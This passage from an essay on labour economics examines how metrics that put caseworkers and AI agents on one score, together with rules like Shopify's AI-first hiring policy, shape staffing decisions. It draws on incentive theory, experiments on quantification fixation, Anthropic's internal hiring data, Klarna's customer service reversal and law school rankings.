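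In their model, a worker divides attention between tasks and receives a fixed wage plus a bonus that rises with measured results. Suppose test scores capture basic skills and nothing captures higher-order thinking. The best bonus rate for basic skills is then proportional to

B_1 − B_2 × (C_12 / C_22)

B_1 is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, and B_2 is the same for higher-order thinking. C is the burden of that effort on the teacher. C_12 is how much extra effort on one task makes the other harder to fit in, and C_22 is how quickly higher-order teaching becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it. If B_1 is 10, B_2 is 20 and the ratio C_12/C_22 is 0.5, the best bonus is zero, even though basic skills are valuable and the test measures them. If the two kinds of teaching make each other easier, C_12 is negative, which raises the best bonus. Noisy measurement and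 a worker's dislike of risk both lower it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a starker result about a builder remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without some of that unmeasured care, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing on time, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. Any bonus for speed would draw all of the builder's attention to speed. The result assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the customer asks.

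Choosing between two workers is somewhat different from paying one. A manager who is only choosing should give an accurate m full weight and add a best guess at u to cover what m misses. But once staff know that the score decides who stays, there is again a reason to tie the decision less closely to it. Keeping one's job is a much stronger incentive than most bonuses, and the caseworker who spent Tuesday on the phone will probably keep the next call short.

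Holmstrom and Milgrom point to evidence that employers take account of what they can't measure. In studies of the electronics industry by Anderson and Schmittlein, the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff, instead of hiring independent representatives on commission, was how hard managers found it to measure an individual's sales. Fast-food chains showed a similar pattern. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no bonus tied to sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory explains this by the company's ownership of the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure and which the company doesn't want its manager to sacrifice for this month's takings. Owners and employees differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it counts against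 the idea that managers simply choose whichever option scores best.

In their model, an employer with two equally able workers should also give one the tasks that are easiest to monitor and the other the hardest. The first worker can then have strong incentives without neglecting anything important. In the benefits office, AI agents would close the routine claims and caseworkers would handle the visits, phone calls and complicated cases, which seems a sensible use of both.

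Splitting the work goes wrong if the office then keeps everyone on the same dashboard. After the split, a caseworker might have an m of 20, a u of 120 and a cost of 60, for a full value of 80, which is 10 more than before. The dashboard would show a value of −40. The division of labour works only if the employer stops judging the second job by the first job's measure, and a shared metric encourages the employer to keep doing so. Some work also can't be split. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a worker on piece rates may always be able to work faster by taking less care within the same task, and the office may not learn that a claim is tangled until somebody talks to the claimant.

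### The Human-AI Substitution Principle

A recent model puts the choice between a person and a machine in terms of cost and risk. In the main result of Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, giving a task to AI lowers an organisation's total cost if and only if

C_A + λR_A < C_H + λR_H

where C is the cost of having the AI or the human do the task, R is the risk that comes with each, and λ is how much the organisation minds risk. For AI, R combines the chance of errors, exposure to regulators and courts, and damage to the organisation's reputation. An AI agent can therefore be much cheaper to run and still lose. Banerjee and Singh expect this in fields such as healthcare and finance, where a mistake can bring heavy penalties.

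The model's predictions about who gets replaced depend on the assumption that, as a job demands more ability, the cost of a capable enough AI rises no faster than the cost of a skilled enough person. Banerjee and Singh argue that human experts need years of training and command higher pay, while a developer can train an AI system once and spread the expense over thousands of deployments. They accept that the assumption may not hold everywhere.

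This assumption is least secure where people have to check the AI's work. In the $400 example above, the review cost $80 and the AI run $5. If harder work takes longer to check and only an expert can do it, part of the AI's cost is the expert's time, which rises with difficulty much as a salary does. Catalini and colleagues build their theory around this problem. They expect the cost of automating work to keep falling, while people's limited time restricts how much of it they can check. So the assumption probably suits routine claims, where a reviewer can spot an error in a minute, better than it suits disputed disability assessments.

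Unmeasured value is harder to include because Banerjee and Singh treat the benefit of completing a task as fixed, whoever completes it. Any difference in the value of the work therefore has to enter as a cost or a risk. In the first example, the AI agent costs 30 and produces 10 less measured output and 25 less unmeasured value than the caseworker. If somebody records both shortfalls as costs, the AI's total is 65 against the caseworker's 60, and the caseworker stays. If somebody records only the measured shortfall, the AI's total is 40 and it replaces the caseworker.

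The risk term can include some of that 25. Claimants who can't reach anybody may complain to a newspaper, which harms the office's reputation, or win an appeal, which costs it money. But if the widower gives up and never complains, his loss costs the office nothing, so a manager who applied the principle carefully, counting every cost and risk to the office, would still leave it out. Better accounting would fix this only if the office also counted harm that it doesn't pay for.

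The fixed benefit also helps explain one of the model's more surprising predictions. If risk stays the same, skilled workers are more exposed to replacement than less skilled ones doing the same task, because they cost more. Suppose one caseworker costs 60, a more experienced colleague costs 80, and the AI's total is 65. Under the model, the office keeps the first caseworker and replaces the second. This holds even if the experienced colleague's decisions leave claimants 40 better off, because the better result counts only if it lowers the office's risk and somebody puts a figure on that reduction.

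Banerjee and Singh also predict that staffing will change in jumps, with an AI agent going from none of the work to all of it once its cost falls just below a threshold. In the first example, a score-led office with thirty identical caseworkers would keep all of them while the AI cost 51 and none once it cost 49. Real offices rarely change so abruptly, because caseworkers differ and contracts have notice periods. Banerjee and Singh acknowledge that other kinds of cost or constraint would produce gradual change. Still, an incomplete score could make the AI look slightly cheaper or the caseworkers slightly less useful, and such small differences matter most near the threshold.

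### How numbers sway a choice

Managers rarely ignore unmeasured value completely. One who watched the caseworker sort out the widower's papers will give that some weight. If that weight is w, the manager compares m + wu − c, and w is 1 for a manager who counts unmeasured value in full. In the first example, the manager picks the AI whenever w is below 0.8. If the AI cost 45, its lead on the score would be only 5, and the manager would choose wrongly only if w were below 0.2. How often an incomplete score changes the decision therefore depends on how heavily managers discount unmeasured value.

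The best evidence comes from 21 preregistered experiments with about 23,000 participants. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between two options, each better in one respect. They randomly varied which attribute was shown as a number and which in words or pictures. People were consistently more likely to choose an option when the attribute it was better on was shown as a number, which Chang and colleagues call quantification fixation.

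One experiment asked 2,000 people to imagine promoting one of two software engineers. The first was more likely to advance through the company (95% against 80%), and the second was more likely to stay (90% against 70%). Some participants saw percentages for one attribute and phrases such as "almost certain" for the other. A key gave the percentage each phrase stood for, so all participants had the same information.

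When advancement and retention both appeared as numbers, 27.9% of people chose the engineer who was more likely to advance. When both appeared in words, 32.7% did, which was not a significant difference. The share rose to 44.2% when only advancement had a number and fell to 21.8% when only retention did. So the distortion came from putting a number on only one side of the trade-off, rather than from a general preference for numbers.

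The same thing happened in other settings:

| Option | Share choosing it when its stronger attribute was a number | Share choosing it when its weaker attribute was a number | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer more likely to advance | 44.2% | 21.8% | 22.4 |
| Intern with the better management grade | 83.8% | 68.9% | 14.9 |
| Paid worker with the better maths score | 66.5% | 54.5% | 12.0 |
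| Hotel with the better rating | 51.6% | 33.0% | 18.6 |
| Charity with the better finance score | 56.0% | 25.9% | 30.1 |

The paid-worker experiment is the closest of these to a real hiring decision. Participants chose between people who had already played three online games. They earned five cents for every trivia question that the person they chose had answered correctly. They could see each candidate's scores in a maths game and a game about angles, one as a number and the other as a partly filled bar. The maths score was the better guide to trivia performance. Participants who saw the angles score as a number gave it too much weight and earned about 6% less than those who saw the maths score as a number.

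Numbers seem to have this pull because people find them easy to compare. In an experiment on funding a local park, scores such as 75 and 25 out of 100 produced the usual effect, a gap of about nine percentage points. Equivalent but awkward scores, such as 51 out of 68 instead of 75 out of 100, eliminated it. In a nationally representative sample, people who felt comfortable with numbers were more susceptible, while actual mathematical ability made no clear difference. Managers who consider themselves good with data may therefore be more susceptible than other people. People don't seem to infer that an attribute matters more because it is expressed as a number. When asked about choosing a restaurant, 72.4% said cost mattered more than travel time when cost was the attribute with a number, and 76.4% said the same when travel time had the number instead.

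Twenty pounds a case and two pounds a case are very easy to compare. If the same effect occurs in the benefits office, the manager will give more weight to the difference in price than to the caseworker's phone calls, even if the manager believes the calls matter more.

It is hard to say how much less. None of the eight main experiments had a person competing with an AI system, and most participants were choosing for imaginary organisations. Participants also received a fair description of both attributes. A typical dashboard has no column for u, so the manager has to remember it unprompted, and the real effect could be larger. The effect could also be smaller, because a manager may have known the caseworker for ten years. Chang and colleagues cite older research in which one victim's story drew more empathy than statistics about many, and the widower's story is of that kind.

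The effect also depends on which numbers the office collects. If it reported appeal rates as prominently as cases closed, and caseworkers did better on appeals, the same bias could favour the caseworkers. In most of the choices that Chang and colleagues studied, the bias changed the decisions of between one in eight and one in four people. That is enough to matter across thousands of staffing decisions, but far too little to make an office choose a caseworker over an AI agent that is cheaper and better in almost every respect.

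### Side by side

A shared metric also lets a manager compare a caseworker directly with a machine. Without it, the manager might judge the caseworker alone or against other caseworkers. The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed in the 1990s that people's preference between two options can reverse depending on whether they judge them separately or together. In one of his experiments, people said what salary they would offer candidates for a job that used a special programming language. One candidate had written 70 programs in the language and had middling grades, while the other had written 10 and had excellent grades. Among people who saw only one candidate, those who saw the one with better grades offered more. People who saw both offered more to the one with more experience.

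Few people know whether ten programs is a lot, so the figure meant little on its own, but anyone can see that 70 is more than ten. Chang and colleagues summarise the theory that grew out of this work, which holds that an attribute is easier to judge when people see the options together, know the range of possible values, or have a natural sense of the scale, as they do for temperature. They add that numbers are easier to compare even when these conditions are the same.

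The caseworker's twelve cases a day is like the ten programs. A manager who doesn't know the job has little idea whether twelve is good until they see it next to the AI agent's 300. Seeing the two figures together can improve a judgment. Experience was surely relevant to the programming job, and people who judged one candidate at a time gave it too little weight. A side-by-side comparison can also reveal that an office has let claimants wait nine weeks because nobody knew that faster was possible. But it only helps people judge the attributes listed for both sides. The AI agent has no entry for listening to a grieving man, so comparing the two doesn't show how well the caseworker does it.

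Showing the person and the machine on separate screens might not help much. In a separate experiment, Chang and colleagues showed people one hotel at a time and asked whether they would book it. Expressing the rating, rather than the price, in numbers still favoured the expensive, highly rated hotel over the cheap one by 28 percentage points. A manager who sees only the caseworker's report could still be swayed by the cost per case if that is the report's only figure.

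Some managers may also lose sight of the difference between the score and its purpose, which accounting researchers call surrogation. For example, a benefits office starts counting closed cases as an indication of whether claimants are getting help, and its managers eventually treat closing cases as the goal. In experiments published in 2012, Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler found that people in a managerial role were more prone to surrogation when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategy than when it depended on several.

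Surrogation is a more serious problem than quantification fixation. A manager who gives unmeasured value too little weight might still change course on hearing about the widower, because the manager agrees that helping him was part of the job. A manager who has come to treat closed cases as the goal will hear the same story as an explanation for why the caseworker closed so few that day. A third manager might understand what the score leaves out and follow it anyway, because head office sees only the score. All three would replace the same caseworker, so their decisions alone would not show which problem the office had.

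### What the public would automate

In *Performance or Principle* (2025), the Harvard Business School researchers Simon Friis and James Riley asked the American public which jobs AI should do. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, 2,357 adults considered jobs from a list of 940 occupations, first with AI as it was and then with an imagined AI that outperformed people at a lower cost. The share of occupations with majority support for automation rose from 30% with the existing AI to 58% with the imagined one.

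These are shares of occupations, not of the public. *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) describes the survey's design in more detail. Each person rated ten occupations, for a total of 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation. With so few raters, an occupation on which the public is evenly split could easily show 40% or 60% support, so the result for any one occupation is unreliable. The overall increase is far too large to be chance, since the confidence intervals are 27% to 33% and 55% to 62%.

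In the terms of the model, the second question raises the AI's m, lowers its c and leaves out u. With that change, support went from a minority to a majority for more than a quarter of occupations. Many of these people may have reasonably thought that a large enough lead on performance and price outweighs whatever a human data entry clerk adds. Others may have responded to the description much as Chang and colleagues' participants responded to numbers. The survey can't separate these explanations, or show whether performance or price had the larger effect, because it changed both at once. Each person also answered the two questions one after the other, so some may have felt they ought to adjust their answer.

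About 42% of occupations lacked majority support even for the better and cheaper AI. To find out why, Friis and Riley asked people how far they agreed with seven statements, such as that a job should stay off-limits to machines "no matter how advanced AI becomes". They classed an occupation as morally repugnant to automate if the average answer was clearly above the midpoint of the scale. About 12% met this standard, including clergy, childcare workers, therapists and funeral directors. Each occupation had only about 25 raters, so some that people object to automating may not have met the standard, and 12% could be too low.

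These objections don't fit the model for the people who hold them. Someone who thinks that no machine should conduct a funeral has a commitment that rules out comparing clergy with AI, like the commitment described earlier about friendship and money. They are not giving the clergy's unmeasured value a high estimate that a good enough AI could exceed. The survey suggests that such commitments are real but cover only a small part of the labour market. Most office work falls outside them, so a benefits caseworker could not count on the protection they give a priest.

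A survey of the public is much better evidence of what customers and voters might tolerate than of what managers would do. The respondents had no budget to meet and no rival with lower costs, and they were judging whole occupations, not a colleague they would have to dismiss. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), an article about the survey, adds that it did not ask respondents about their own occupations. "It's easy for respondents to say all this hypothetically," Riley says in the article, and people may feel differently when it starts happening.

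Managers could be more willing than the public to automate because they see the savings, or less willing because they see what the work involves. Workers' own views don't settle this either. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) asked people about 844 tasks in their own occupations, and they favoured automation for 46.1% of them, even after thinking about job losses and how much they enjoyed the work. But a caseworker who is happy to have filing automated has not necessarily agreed to have the whole job automated. Workers' preferences also had little to do with how people were using AI at the time. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of usage of Anthropic's Claude in the winter of 2024–25.

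Downes and colleagues' own research comes somewhat closer to actual decisions. They asked academics and communications professionals which of their tasks they gave to generative AI and why. People gave some tasks to AI and kept others, for moral as well as practical reasons. One academic would use AI to find the key points for a lecture but not to write the whole lecture, because "that wouldn't be my contribution". These professionals were deciding only for themselves and knew what their work involved beyond the finished document, whereas a manager with a dashboard decides for someone else, often with less knowledge of the work. To find out how much the dashboard matters, researchers would have to give managers the same staff, software and prices, vary only whether the staff and software appear on a common score, and record whom the managers keep.

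## How comparisons become rules for hiring and staffing

A rule saves managers from having to compare a caseworker with an AI agent every time a post becomes vacant. The benefits office could decide, for example, to leave a post empty unless its team can show that AI agents are unable to do the work. The office would then choose AI even when the comparison was inconclusive.

### Shopify's rule

Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, sent staff a memo with a rule of this kind in late March 2025 and shared it on X. Before asking for more people or resources, "teams must demonstrate why they cannot get what they want done using AI" (Nolan, 2025, *Shopify CEO tells employees to prove AI can’t do jobs*). Lütke also made effective use of AI a basic expectation for everyone at the company, including executives, and added questions about it to performance and peer reviews.

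Teams at most companies already have to show that there is enough work for a new post. Shopify also requires them to show that AI can't do the work, so they don't get the post if nobody can tell whether it can. Suppose managers ask for 100 new posts. AI could clearly do the work of 30 and clearly couldn't do the work of another 30, and for the remaining 40 nobody can tell. With the same software and the same evidence, a company that refuses a post only on proof that AI can do the work fills 70 posts, while a company that requires proof that AI can't do it fills 30.

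Proving that AI can't do something is hard because a failed attempt shows only that one person failed with one model and one set of instructions. Lütke wrote in the memo that many people give up when their first prompt doesn't produce the ideal result, so a team that reports a failure can expect someone to tell it to try again. The proof also goes out of date. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks between March and October 2026, so if a team showed in March that agents couldn't do a job, its finding might have been wrong by October.

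Evidence that AI can do the work is much easier to produce, but it can mislead. At October's success rate of 46%, an agent given three independent attempts at such a task would succeed at least once 84% of the time (1 − 0.54³). A manager who saw only the successful attempt might conclude that the company doesn't need another person, even though the agent would fail more than half of its attempts.

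The rule is hardest to meet for work whose value nobody records. A team of caseworkers could count the claims an AI agent gets wrong, but the team would struggle to show in advance that someone like the widower will need an afternoon on the phone next year.

It is still reasonable to ask teams to show that AI can't do the work before they hire. Managers often want larger teams than their company needs, and a team that has never tried AI doesn't know whether it needs another person. The rule may do little more than make teams experiment if whoever approves new posts accepts an honest account of where agents failed, but it is nearly a hiring freeze if they expect something close to certainty.

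Lütke has since played down another part of the memo, the AI question in staff reviews. Dobler (2026), in *Tobi Lütke*, reported in November that the question never counted. A review question can prompt people to use AI even if nobody scores the answers, but the condition on new posts determines whether a team can hire a person.

By then Lütke was also complaining that some staff were throwing "slop grenades", AI output so poor that colleagues had to spend extra time fixing it, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Shopify CEO says employees' 'slop grenades' are making more work*. A team under Shopify's rule could easily miss this time, like other time spent on review, because the AI appears to have done the job while the repairs are counted in somebody else's working hours. Lütke did not conclude that Shopify should use less AI. About half of the company's proposed code changes now start automatically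 from conversations in its chat system, according to a Chinese account of a podcast interview, 华尔街见闻's *电商巨头：绝大部分企业都用错了AI*. But Lütke also argued there that people must make the important decisions, because a machine can't take responsibility for them.

Shopify's rule doesn't seem to have come from a shared metric. Lütke issued it months before OpenAI published GDPval, and it requires a demonstration but doesn't mention a win rate or a cost per task. An executive convinced that AI can do most things can evidently shift the burden of proof without such a metric. That counts somewhat against the proposed chain, in which choices based on a score lead to the rule.

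The British government has a test that works almost the other way round. In March 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said officials should not spend substantive time on tasks that digital tools or AI could do better, faster and to the same standard. On a strict reading, a task stays with the official until somebody shows that AI does it better. Under this test, people would get the 40 doubtful posts out of the 100 in the example. But Starmer's principle covers the work of existing officials, while Shopify's rule covers only requests for more staff and resources.

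A principle announced in a speech has little effect until departments use it to set budgets or approve posts. To apply this principle consistently, they would need some way to measure "better" and "faster" for both officials and AI. So a rule can create demand for a shared metric, as well as result from one.

### Posts that nobody advertises

Employers can apply such a rule without dismissing anyone. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic researchers held 66 interviews at 58 American businesses that use the company's AI system, Claude. Neely's *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026) reports that two-thirds of the businesses said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have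 needed, and about a third came from not replacing people who resigned.

Two-thirds is not an estimate for the whole economy, because the researchers chose these businesses for their variety (Faisal, 2026, *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*) and all of them were Anthropic's customers. Cutting jobs was rarely the main use of AI. *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports that among the uses with a clear benefit, 55% raised output and 19% cut costs. Nine companies had cut back on outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal services. The people who lost that work were never on the companies' own staff, which is one reason a count of layoffs can miss displacement.

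Leaving a post unfilled also avoids the kind of exchange that Raz thought people resent. A company that dismisses a caseworker and buys software trades a particular person for money. Never advertising the job is much the same trade, but nobody can say whom the company gave up. Neely adds that a hiring freeze needs no announcement or consultation and leaves no one to object.

Managers also have less to compare when they are deciding whether to hire someone new. A manager who considers replacing an existing caseworker may remember the widower's phone call. For someone who hasn't been hired, the manager has only an average salary and an average number of cases to set against the AI agent's record. In the earlier model, the new person's unmeasured value u is entirely a guess, and a manager who doesn't want to guess will probably use m − c alone.

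One company in the study cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after an AI agent started checking documents against its approval rules. This is probably a good use of the agent if the rules cover what matters, because checking documents against written rules involves little that a metric would miss. Another company decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could now query its databases themselves with AI. Neely points out that junior analysts learn what to question in the results by writing those queries and defending them. Comparing cost per query would leave out that training, and the company might not notice the loss until it needed experienced analysts several years later.

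### Anthropic's own workforce

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about a single company. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a detailed Chinese summary, the paper draws on Anthropic's employment records, logs of AI use, output figures, staff surveys, internal messages, calendars, interviewers' scorecards for job applicants, and 17 long interviews with employees.

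Junior people made up 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 and 9% in 2026. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. Both are shares of a growing company, as Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) stresses. Anthropic tripled in size in a year, and the technical share of its staff fell only from 61% to 56%. If all these changes covered the same period, the number of junior technical staff would have changed by a factor of

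3 × (56/61) × (14/21) ≈ 1.8

The periods don't match exactly, but Anthropic almost certainly employed more junior technical people in mid-2026 than in early 2025. It would have employed 50% more of them in mid-2026 if juniors had kept their earlier share of technical staff. If AI caused that shortfall, it displaced people the company would otherwise have hired.

In an April 2026 survey, around a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI. Most managers said AI had changed the skills they looked for. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes an interviewee who said that AI's effect on performance engineers, who make software run faster, "basically overnight changed what we were looking for". Hochstein infers that managers think agents can do the well-defined tasks juniors usually get, but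 don't yet trust them with a senior engineer's judgement. Well-defined tasks are also the easiest to score, as Catalini and colleagues would expect.

华尔街见闻 reports that the number of junior employees grew more slowly in jobs where people used Claude for more complex work. This would fit with AI taking over junior work. But those jobs may also involve harder problems, which would lead managers to hire experienced people anyway.

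By August 2026, AI agents that employees directed interactively were logging six hours for every hour the employees worked. Token Runner explains that the researchers counted the running time of these sessions, left out waits of more than 30 minutes and assumed a 40-hour week for each employee. The ratio is the study's closest equivalent to the benefits office's 25 to 1, but managers don't appear to have based their hiring on it. Internal discussion of needing fewer junior technical staff began in January, before agents' total hours first overtook people's. That happened in March, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, or in May, according to the Guardian's account of the study.

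Anthropic's other measures concern output. The number of code changes per engineer rose fivefold in six months. To find out how much of the increase came from AI, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who had not yet done so. Their method, two-way fixed effects, has the general form

y_it = a_i + b_t + δA_it + e_it

where y_it is the number of code changes engineer i makes in month t, and A_it is 1 once that engineer has adopted an agent and 0 before. The term a_i covers lasting differences between engineers, b_t covers anything that affects everyone in the same month, and e_it is whatever remains. The coefficient δ is then the change that goes with adoption, and the researchers found a clear increase.

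The main weakness of this comparison is that, as they caution, "tool adoption is not random." Suppose an engineer starts using an agent in March because a new project needs a lot of code that month. The engineer's output would have risen even without the agent, but neither a_i nor b_t captures a change in one person's workload, so the method attributes the whole increase to the agent.

More code could also mean worse code, so the researchers compared agent-written and human-written code for the same employee, in the same month and part of the codebase. They found no significant difference in how much was deleted or reversed within 90 days. This is fairly good evidence against a large increase in obviously bad code, though code can also last 90 days because nobody has looked at it.

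Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) summarises doubts that outside researchers expressed to the Guardian. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said Anthropic's report reads like the work of a company that wants to sell shares, and noted that no independent auditor had assessed it. The Guardian expected Anthropic to list on the stock market as early as November. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called it "shortsighted" to hire fewer entry-level workers while moving software development to AI, and found it strange to describe human attention as a "bottleneck".

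Posada's point is a good reason to discount the report's more dramatic language, such as its description of employees as "a thin layer" on top of a growing body of agents. Investors would probably like to hear that Anthropic's product does the work of six people. The point is a weaker reason to doubt the hiring shares, which come from personnel records, although Anthropic decides who counts as junior. Wilmers and colleagues also include less flattering findings. Anthropic gives employees equity, tracks which jobs are at risk and moves people into new roles, but the researchers concede that "none directly address the slowdown in junior hires".

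Baker objects to the word "bottleneck", and whether it fits depends on what the company is trying to maximise. Agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in their sessions waiting for a person, which is a problem if the aim is to keep agents busy. But Hochstein notes that the study never discusses whether keeping them busy matters to the business. A company that aimed to maximise agent-hours would see people mainly as the cause of delays, even when the delay was someone reading the agent's work before using it.

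### Comparisons that favour people

Nolan reported in the article on Shopify that Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of the payments company Klarna, has equated its chatbot with 700 human customer service agents and has talked about AI eventually shrinking the workforce. Klarna first published the figure in February 2024, after the chatbot's first month. The figure is a very simple shared metric because it expresses the software's work as a number of employees.

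In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost when organising customer service, and that quality had suffered. The company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. It kept using the assistant, and in November 2025 it said the assistant was doing work equivalent to that of 853 agents.

Klarna's experience fits the model in which a score is accurate for most of the work and wrong for some of it. Its AI assistant could handle many routine questions more cheaply, but the company had relied on it too much for customers who needed a person. Klarna took 15 months to say so publicly, even though unhappy customers can complain or leave. A benefits office might take much longer, because its claimants can't get their benefits elsewhere.

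Heavy use of AI can also make people look cheap. If agents run for six hours for every hour an employee works, and the employee costs $120 an hour, the computing bill exceeds the cost of the employee once an agent-hour costs more than $20. The team may still be good value if it produces far more than it used to, but a finance director who had to cut its budget could save more by limiting the agents than by dismissing everyone who directs them.

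People also become more valuable when there is more AI output than anyone can check. Using Anthropic's figures, Hochstein reports that a person in finance and accounting would need 43 hours just to read what their agents write in a week. In engineering and research, it would take 424 hours, more than twice the 168 hours in a week. Nobody needs to read every word, and one agent can check another's work. But if agents spend most of their time waiting for people, adding a person may help more than adding an agent, even though a comparison of cost per task would show only that the person is more expensive.

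Some of Anthropic's customers reached similar conclusions. Ten of the 58 companies had hired more people because of AI, mainly to introduce the tools. 虎嗅网 reports that the operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruitment dashboard with AI but dropped the idea after doing the sums. A company with a Shopify-style rule could make the same calculations, but only if someone thought the job was worth arguing for.

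### Testing what the metric caused

AI has not displaced many workers so far. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, found no significant effect of AI on the American labour market in an analysis that Fortune (2026) covered in July. Unemployment in June was 4.2%. The clearest signs of an effect are among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) examined payroll records up to September 2025. In the occupations most exposed to AI, it found a 16% relative fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25, while employment among experienced workers held steady. The study controlled for shocks to whole firms, so a company that shrank in every department could not produce this result.

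Even this decline may not all be due to AI. Morgan Frank of Case Western Reserve University found that the job market in exposed occupations was getting worse before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, according to Bot Mutiny. Employers' explanations don't help much, because a company can attribute layoffs to AI that it would have made anyway. Former employees of the payments company Block, for example, blamed its layoffs on overhiring during the pandemic, Futurism reports.

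Even if AI caused some of these losses, metrics may have played no part. A company that starts comparing cost per task and then hires fewer people might be responding to the comparison, or it might have hired fewer people anyway because AI had become cheaper. The measured cost advantage would be the same in both cases. A company may also decide to cut staff first and then buy a dashboard to justify it.

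The best test would introduce the metric at different times in similar offices. Suppose a benefits agency has many offices, each with 30 caseworkers and the same AI agents at the same price. It randomly chooses half of them to get a dashboard that shows caseworkers and agents together, and the others keep separate reports. A year later, the offices with the dashboard have an average of 22 caseworkers and the others have 27. The effect of the dashboard is

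(22 − 30) − (27 − 30) = −5

so the dashboard accounts for five of the eight lost posts. The other three would have gone anyway, perhaps because the agents had improved. Random choice matters here because it prevents offices that were already planning cuts from choosing the dashboard.

The agency would then have to keep tracking staffing. If the other offices also fell to 22 the following year, the dashboard would only have brought the job losses forward, which is largely what the sceptic expects. If they stayed at 27 while the agents kept getting cheaper, the dashboard would have changed how many people the agency employed in the longer run. The agency should also track appeals and whether claimants stayed housed, because otherwise it couldn't tell whether the dashboard had led managers to cut useful posts or helped them find unnecessary ones.

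Changing what the dashboard measures would reveal even more. If an office switched from counting closed cases to counting claimants still housed after six months, and its managers then kept more caseworkers, the price of the software could not explain the change.

Researchers could also check whether hiring changes at score thresholds that have no special significance for costs. One is a 50% win rate on a benchmark such as GDPval, which looks like the point at which AI matches a professional. In the earlier $400 example, trying AI first saves money once its success rate passes about 21%, and other employers will have different break-even points. If employers respond only to cost, hiring should fall gradually as AI improves. If hiring fell suddenly in occupations where AI has just reached 51%, but not in those where it stands at 49%, that would be hard to explain unless employers were reacting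 to the score.

Of these companies, Klarna offers the most support for the view that metrics affect hiring. It had a capable assistant throughout, and it hired people after its chief executive said it had given cost too much weight. But this is one executive's explanation, and customer complaints may also have shown Klarna that the assistant cost more than it had thought. Anthropic's study is harder to interpret because the agents were improving quickly while managers changed whom they hired. Shopify introduced its rule without any apparent shared metric, so its case provides little evidence about what such a metric causes.

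Payroll records could provide a larger test. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the decline was concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than helping people do it. Researchers could use the same records and sort occupations by how fully employers already measured workers' output before 2022. If metrics contribute to displacement, the decline among young workers should be larger in the heavily measured occupations. Researchers would have to compare occupations in which AI is equally capable and equally cheap. Otherwise, the difference could arise because AI improves fastest at whatever people can measure, as Catalini and colleagues describe.

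## How people and their work change when they are scored

A caseworker who learns that the office ranks staff by cases closed will probably work differently, perhaps by ending calls like the widower's after ten minutes. Sociologists call it reactivity when people and organisations change their behaviour because someone is measuring them. Reactivity affects the comparison with AI because it may slowly turn the caseworker's job into the one the AI agent does best.

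### Law schools and their rankings

The best-studied case is the ranking of American law schools that *U.S. News & World Report* has published every year since 1990. Espeland and Sauder described its effects in an article, *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), and a book, *Engines of Anxiety* (2016). They interviewed more than 200 students, deans and other administrators for the book, according to its publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation. The deans detested the rankings, and one compared them to a cockroach infestation, as Good Authority recounts, but they still worked hard to move their schools up.

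The 2007 article explains this with two mechanisms. One is commensuration, which makes every school's position depend on every other's. The other is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people act on a ranking and so make it true. Suppose two schools are equally good, but an error ranks one ten places lower. Strong applicants go elsewhere, so its test scores fall. Academics at other schools also rate it lower in a survey that covers schools many of them barely know. By the following year, the two schools really do differ.

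How long such an error lasts depends on how strongly people react. If g_t is the gap between the schools in year t, a simple version is

g_(t+1) = d + k g_t

where d is the difference the formula would find if nobody reacted, and k is the share of each year's gap that people's reactions carry into the next. With d at zero and k at 0.3, a mistaken gap of ten places shrinks to three the next year and about one the year after. But if d is ten every year, the gap settles at 10/(1 − 0.3), or about 14. Moderate reactions therefore exaggerate real differences more than they preserve false ones, though an error would hardly fade if k were close to 1. Espeland and Sauder's interviews show that people react in these ways, but interviews can't supply a value for k.

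Schools moved money towards whatever the formula counted. They offered scholarships to applicants with high test scores and printed glossy brochures for the academics who filled in the survey. The formula also counted spending per student, and in 2005 the *New York Times* reported that the University of Illinois had valued its law students' access to legal databases at $8.78 million, about eighty times what the school paid for it.

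Law schools also changed how they admitted students. Scores on the Law School Admission Test made up 12.5% of a school's rank and affected another 25% through the survey of academics, according to Higher Ed Dive. Schools routinely gave these scores more weight than anything else in an application, which reduced Black and Latino enrolment and moved financial aid towards wealthier white and Asian applicants. Some schools placed students with low scores in part-time programmes, which the ranking excluded for years.

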